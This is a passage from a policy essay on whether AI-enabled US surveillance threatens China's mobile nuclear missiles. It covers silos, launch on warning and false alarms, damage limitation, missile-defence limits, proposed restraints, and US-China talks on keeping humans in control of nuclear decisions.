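The types of weapon China appears to be pursuing are stronger evidence for coercion than the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon says that China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Such weapons would add little to retaliation against American cities, but China could use them, or threaten to, against American bases in Asia. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) writes that American strategists tend to expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war. He doubts that this is China's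 plan, because Chinese strategists believe their conventional forces are overtaking America's in East Asia and expect the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power. Escalating first would therefore favor the United States. But he also reports that Chinese military documents contemplate nuclear threats to deter conventional attacks on strategic targets. Smaller weapons could make such threats possible, or let China answer a limited American nuclear strike with a similar one.

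### What China's new forces suggest

Another way to test the explanations is to ask what China would build if it expected the United States to be able to track its trucks.

| What China is building | Value if the United States can track trucks | Other reasons to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | High with launch on warning, otherwise limited | Rapid and visible growth |
| Road-mobile launchers | Lower as tracking improves | Tracking may fail |
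| Missile submarines | High if the submarines are quiet | Great-power status |
| Early-warning radars and satellites | High | Missile defence; following American and Russian practice |
| Low-yield weapons | Little | Limited nuclear war or coercion |

Silos are a strange choice for a country that wants its missiles to survive by hiding. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, includes a calculation based on Wu's 2020 model in which no Chinese silo survives an accurate American nuclear strike. Even if China filled all the new silos by 2035, only two or three missiles would survive.

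Silos can still protect the trucks by using up American warheads. Suppose the United States keeps half of its 1,800 deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, as CSIS assumes, and fires two at each of China's 343 silos. That uses 686 of the 900 available and leaves 214 for the trucks. By Li's figures, the United States would need at least 264 warheads to destroy 132 trucks moving at 20 km/h if it had to cover every road they could have reached. But if it could track each truck until impact, 132 accurate warheads might be enough, and the silos might no longer protect the trucks.

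China is also still adding road-mobile missiles, which suggests its planners do not expect concealment to fail completely. CSIS finds that very few would survive a surprise attack in peacetime, when they are in garrison, but many more would survive on high alert. If American surveillance keeps improving, however, a strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads.

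CSIS also considers Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, in which Israel said it had destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force. Israel had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled in drones, so satellites were only part of the threat. About two-thirds of the launchers still survived, and a disarming strike on China would have to destroy a far larger share of its force across a much larger country.

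Quiet submarines would be a more natural response to the tracking of trucks. Xi told the navy in 2018 that China's sea-based nuclear forces "need to massively develop", but the fleet is still small and noisy. Beijing could be worried about its trucks and still have such a fleet, because quiet submarines take a long time to develop. CSIS suggests that China may hope its large land-based force can compensate in the meantime.

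The combination of silos and early-warning sensors fits the surveillance explanation best, because missiles launched before an attack lands do not need to be hidden. The Pentagon thinks China very likely intends its loaded silos for launch on warning. But the combination would also make sense if China feared only that American warheads had become more accurate, or if its military simply wanted what the American and Russian militaries already had. The order of construction is also odd, because by CSIS's count China had only three early-warning satellites in orbit in 2025, five years after it began the silo fields. Zhao's explanation accounts more easily for building the silos first, since satellite pictures of them could impress Washington before the warning system was ready.

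The dates make it unlikely that AI started the buildup. Chinese analysts already worried about surveillance in 2015 and 2016, but the United States had no network of satellites for tracking trucks then, and the AI that now concerns these analysts did not exist. AI could still affect how far the buildup goes, since Beijing announced in March 2026 that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent.

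### Launch on warning and false alarms

Under launch on warning, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of an enemy's missiles soon after take-off. Ground radars later pick up the missiles or their warheads and help estimate where they are heading. Leaders then decide whether to fire back before the warheads arrive.

Launch on warning works only for missiles that already carry warheads and can fire within minutes, but China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage in peacetime. Launch on warning is also less useful against cruise missiles and stealth bombers, which are harder to detect because they give off much less heat than a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China wants to detect these weapons mainly to shoot them down, rather than to trigger nuclear retaliation. Launchers within reach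 of such weapons would therefore still need to hide.

The greater danger is a false alarm. A country that launches on warning relies on its sensors and has only minutes to check them, whereas one that waits for the first explosion knows it is under attack. The United States reduces the risk by requiring two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. If each gave a false alarm in one hour out of every 10,000, or a little less than once a year, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same hour only about once in 11,000 years.

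Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm rule of this kind, but they say they can't be highly confident because its system is so secret. Chinese military researchers are working on software, some of it using AI, that combines data from several sensors into a single assessment. This can speed up the assessment and reduce errors from any one sensor. But officers who see only the combined result may not know whether the satellites and the radars each detected an attack, and one software fault could mislead them about both.

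In the Chinese military's newspaper, an expert cited the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control is a weaker safeguard when the person deciding has only a few minutes and a single confident assessment from a computer. Richter and Tom say that separate AI assessments for each type of sensor would be a sign that China was keeping an independent check.

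## How has the United States responded, and what restraints have been proposed?

Since the late 1990s, American officials have repeatedly told China that their homeland missile defence system is defensive and not aimed at China. In the Brookings essay, Li Bin complains that they never offered a substantial explanation. Their answer was unlikely to satisfy him, because the United States could fire the same interceptors at Chinese warheads as at North Korean ones.

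In January 2025 President Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome, a much larger system of air and missile defences for the whole country. His executive order called for defences against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which for truck-mounted missiles requires finding the trucks. Li cites Guo Xiaobing, of China's Institute of Contemporary International Relations, who noted that the United States had never before publicly aimed its strategic missile defences at rivals of similar strength. Liu, in *China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*, reports that the two countries criticised Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025 and accused Washington of making nuclear war more likely.

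Washington has been less direct about mutual vulnerability, a condition in which neither side can escape the other's retaliation. Glaser and Fetter note that the Obama administration took no clear position on it in the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy. Chinese experts wondered why the United States could not answer the simple question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?"

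The United States still has not said plainly whether it accepts that it is vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation. According to Zhao's 2026 study, Washington denies that it plans to fight and win nuclear wars, but regards damage limitation as a rational aim that its superior forces make possible. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. A plan to keep a nuclear war small makes most sense if the enemy could do terrible damage in a large one. Colby's approach therefore seems to assume some US vulnerability, though this is an inference, not declared policy.

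### The argument over damage limitation

The simplest argument for damage limitation is that fewer Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war. Its supporters also expect benefits in peacetime. If the United States had less to fear from retaliation, its threats to defend its allies would be more believable and it could bargain harder in a crisis. Japan and South Korea would then have less reason to build nuclear weapons of their own.

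Li describes a further American worry, that accepting mutual vulnerability could make China feel freer to start a conventional war. The reasoning, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox, is that if both countries are sure nuclear war would ruin them, China may conclude that the United States would never let a conventional war become nuclear.

Glaser and Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should give up damage limitation against China, though they did not claim it was impossible. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined "assured destruction" as killing 20–25% of the enemy's population and destroying half its industry. Later calculations that included the effects of fire suggested that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill 20% of Americans. In 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, with the destructive power of roughly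 45 to 90 such weapons. The United States had to stop only about half of that force to push China below McNamara's standard, and Glaser and Fetter thought it could easily do so.

But McNamara chose his standard to show that damage limitation against the Soviet Union was hopeless, so he could set the acceptable level of damage very high. His standard is a poor guide for a president deciding whether to risk war over Taiwan, who would hardly consider losing 15% of the population a success. Keeping damage below a stricter limit is much harder.

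Their main objection was that damage limitation would bring little benefit and create serious risks. They expected American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, to be able to stop China from winning a major war. They also expected the danger of escalation to deter China even if the United States could not limit the damage. If China feared losing its missiles, it might use a few of them early in a war, or loosen its controls and make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. If the United States stopped trying to destroy China's deterrent, both countries could have the forces they needed at the same time.

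The conventional balance now gives this argument less support. If Chinese strategists are right that their forces are overtaking America's in East Asia, a nuclear advantage would be worth more to Washington. It would also be harder to get. Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 Chinese intercontinental missiles by 2030, but China's truck-mounted launchers alone already exceed that number.

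Technology could favor the other side of the debate. Glaser and Fetter accepted that the long-term result would depend on whether the United States could reliably find and destroy mobile targets. They left out stealthy drones and networks of ground sensors, which other experts had identified. The new radar satellites and AI make this part of their case weaker than it was in 2016.

Supporters of damage limitation can also reply that even partial protection would save millions of lives, which is true if it doesn't change the chance of war. But if damage limitation halved deaths in a nuclear war and doubled the chance of one, expected deaths would not change. Nobody can measure either effect well, so people who agree about the technology can still disagree about the policy.

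### Proposed restraints

The proposals address different parts of the Chinese fear, and the ones that are easiest to check do the least about surveillance.

| Proposal | Fear it addresses | What each side would give up | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge mutual vulnerability | The United States wants to disarm China | US: ambiguity. China: a justification for its buildup | The words, but not the intention |
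| Principles of behaviour and joint studies | Misjudged capabilities and intentions | Both: some secrecy | Partly |
| Restraint in tracking launchers | Exposure of the trucks | US: a military advantage. China: perhaps similar systems | Hardly |
| Limits on missile defence | Interception of surviving missiles | US: protection. China: perhaps some of its own defences | Fixed sites, yes; ships and satellites, less so |
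| Launch notification | A test mistaken for an attack | Both: secrecy about tests | Yes |
| No first use | An American nuclear first strike | US: an option for defending allies. China: little | No |

Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, warned that China might come to want nuclear forces for managing escalation as well as a secure ability to retaliate, which would make the competition much harder to contain. China may already have moved in that direction, since the Pentagon thinks it is probably pursuing low-yield warheads.

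An acknowledgement would not require the United States to give up any weapons, but a later president could withdraw it, and Beijing might not believe it while work on Golden Dome continued. Li writes that American participants in nuclear dialogues often favor strategic stability but cannot stop their government from deploying weapons that undermine it. American opponents of an acknowledgement worry about its effect on allies and on China's conventional ambitions. Zhao's own account of the buildup suggests another risk. If Xi wanted a larger arsenal to make Washington more cautious, he might take the acknowledgement as proof that the buildup had worked.

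In his 2024 report, Zhao proposed talks on principles of behaviour and joint studies by experts from both countries. Such studies could help because some of the fear may rest on mistakes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 58 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2016 to 2020. It found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

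A joint team could use public data to estimate how often radar satellites would detect a missile truck, much as Li did alone in 2007. But neither government would reveal its relevant secrets, such as how well US satellites work or how China hides its launchers. If the team found that the trucks were easy to track, the study would increase China's fear. Chinese leaders might also never hear the results, since according to Zhao they exclude many nuclear experts from their deliberations.

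CSET's recommendation is modest, but it comes closest to addressing the fear that AI-enabled surveillance could threaten China's nuclear deterrent. It advises American military leaders to weigh the costs and benefits before developing certain AI systems, such as one that would autonomously track Chinese road-mobile launchers. CSET does not propose a ban, and it also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI by restricting the Chinese military's access to data and advanced chips. It is unsure whether China would show restraint in return, but sees some reason for hope because Chinese experts often cite the American lead to justify more Chinese investment.

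Even if both governments wanted a limit on tracking, they would struggle to define one, because the satellites that track China's nuclear forces would also be used in a conventional war to find ships, air defences and trucks carrying conventional missiles. The DF-26 adds to the problem because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Pentagon would object to a ban on tracking it, since the ban would protect a missile that China could fire at American bases at the start of a war.

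Software is even harder to check. China can count American satellites and observe their orbits, but it cannot see what a computer in the United States does with the data. The same program could detect fuel tankers one day and missile launchers the next. Even if the United States let Chinese inspectors examine the program, which is very unlikely, it could change the program after they left.

The United States could in principle promise not to point its satellites' radars at certain areas. This limit would be somewhat easier to check, because China could detect the radar pulses with receivers on the ground. But China would have to say which areas mattered, which would help an attacker, and the receivers would not detect a satellite that was only taking photographs or listening for radio signals. Any treaty on the number of missiles would create a further difficulty, because the satellites used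 to count China's silos could also be used to look for its trucks.

**Limits on missile defence.** A limit on interceptors would require the United States to find more of China's mobile launchers, though it would not make them harder to find. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, eventually allowed Washington and Moscow 100 interceptors each. If the United States had 100 and fired four at each warhead, it could engage 25 warheads. On the same assumptions as in the earlier example, it would then have to destroy 107 of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers before its defences could stop the rest. With 400 interceptors, it would have to destroy only 32.

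Satellites can see interceptor silos and large radars on land. They cannot easily count interceptors on warships, because the launch tubes also hold other missiles, and it might be hard to tell an interceptor in orbit from another kind of satellite. The larger obstacle is political, since a low limit on interceptors would mean abandoning Golden Dome and might leave the United States with too few as North Korea's arsenal grew.

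A launch notification agreement would require the United States and China to tell each other before testing long-range missiles. China has had such an agreement with Russia since 2009, and it gave the United States advance notice of a test over the Pacific in September 2024. Compliance is easy to check because infrared satellites detect the launches. Regular notification would be useful because the risk of mistaking a test for an attack becomes more serious as China moves towards launch on warning, but it would not help hide China's mobile missile launchers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) lists the lack of risk-reduction mechanisms among the sources of nuclear danger between the two countries.

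**No first use.** China has long called on the other nuclear powers to join it in promising not to use nuclear weapons first. An American promise would address the fear of a nuclear first strike, but the United States could still track China's launchers and attack them with conventional weapons. Washington objects because it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first if an enemy threatens its own or its allies' vital interests. Many Americans also doubt China's promise, partly because of the private suggestion that it may not apply after a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. Neither side could verify the other's intentions, so China would probably judge an American promise by whether the United States kept building the capabilities for a nuclear first strike.

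### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover surveillance or conventional missile attacks on launchers. The United States could use an AI system to search satellite images, identify a launcher, predict its route and recommend a strike, and still comply as long as a person decided whether to use a nuclear weapon.

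The statement was probably easier to agree on because it was narrow. Neither leader wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither had to give up a weapon or a sensor. Li sees no major obstacle to a consensus on human control, and Perry World House thinks cooperation may have better prospects where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other AI or nuclear issues.

Some Chinese scholars want to build on it. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposes that the two governments discuss what each means by human control and resume talks on strategic stability. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, also suggests they consider promising not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems, for example by corrupting its data. Another proposal is a gradual ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned vehicles,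 beginning in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. These steps could make a mistaken launch less likely but would not stop the United States from looking for trucks. Jiang concedes that they "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances.

### The record of dialogue

American organisers of nuclear dialogues often complain that their Chinese counterparts are passive. Li replies that Washington has created most of the obstacles. In the early 1990s China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had said it was willing to host Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site, but then refused. In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began an official exchange, which ended after a congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American warhead designs. A series of conferences in California ran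 from 1998 to 2016, but the George W. Bush administration asked the organisers to take strategic stability off the agenda. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on a Chinese military department whose experts could have contributed to such talks.

Li's account comes from a Chinese participant and does not cover the most recent breakdown in the talks, which was Beijing's choice. The two governments last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China declined to continue because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 officials from both countries met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

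Contacts on AI and military crises have since increased. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned an AI dialogue for November. They had held their first one earlier in September as part of trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Trade talks are unlikely to cover much about how the Pentagon searches for missile launchers.

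Nuclear weapons came up at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, the first time Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had all met. The last of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It also repeats the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which the five main nuclear powers had endorsed in January 2022. The three leaders set no limits on weapons and announced no practical steps, and their declaration does not mention AI, surveillance or missile defence.

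US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of an agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The broader version would extend the 2024 statement to conventional strikes on launchers, but under either version AI could still find and follow the launchers. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

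In a more encouraging sign for arms control, Xi did not repeat in Shenzhen China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. China may still hold that position, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that it wanted the United States to give up 2,000 nuclear weapons. By Zhao's count of about 3,700 operational American warheads, that would leave about 1,700. A cut of that size would do little to protect China's missile trucks unless they could keep moving while American warheads were in flight.

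Unofficial talks also continue. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reported in November that former senior US officials had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
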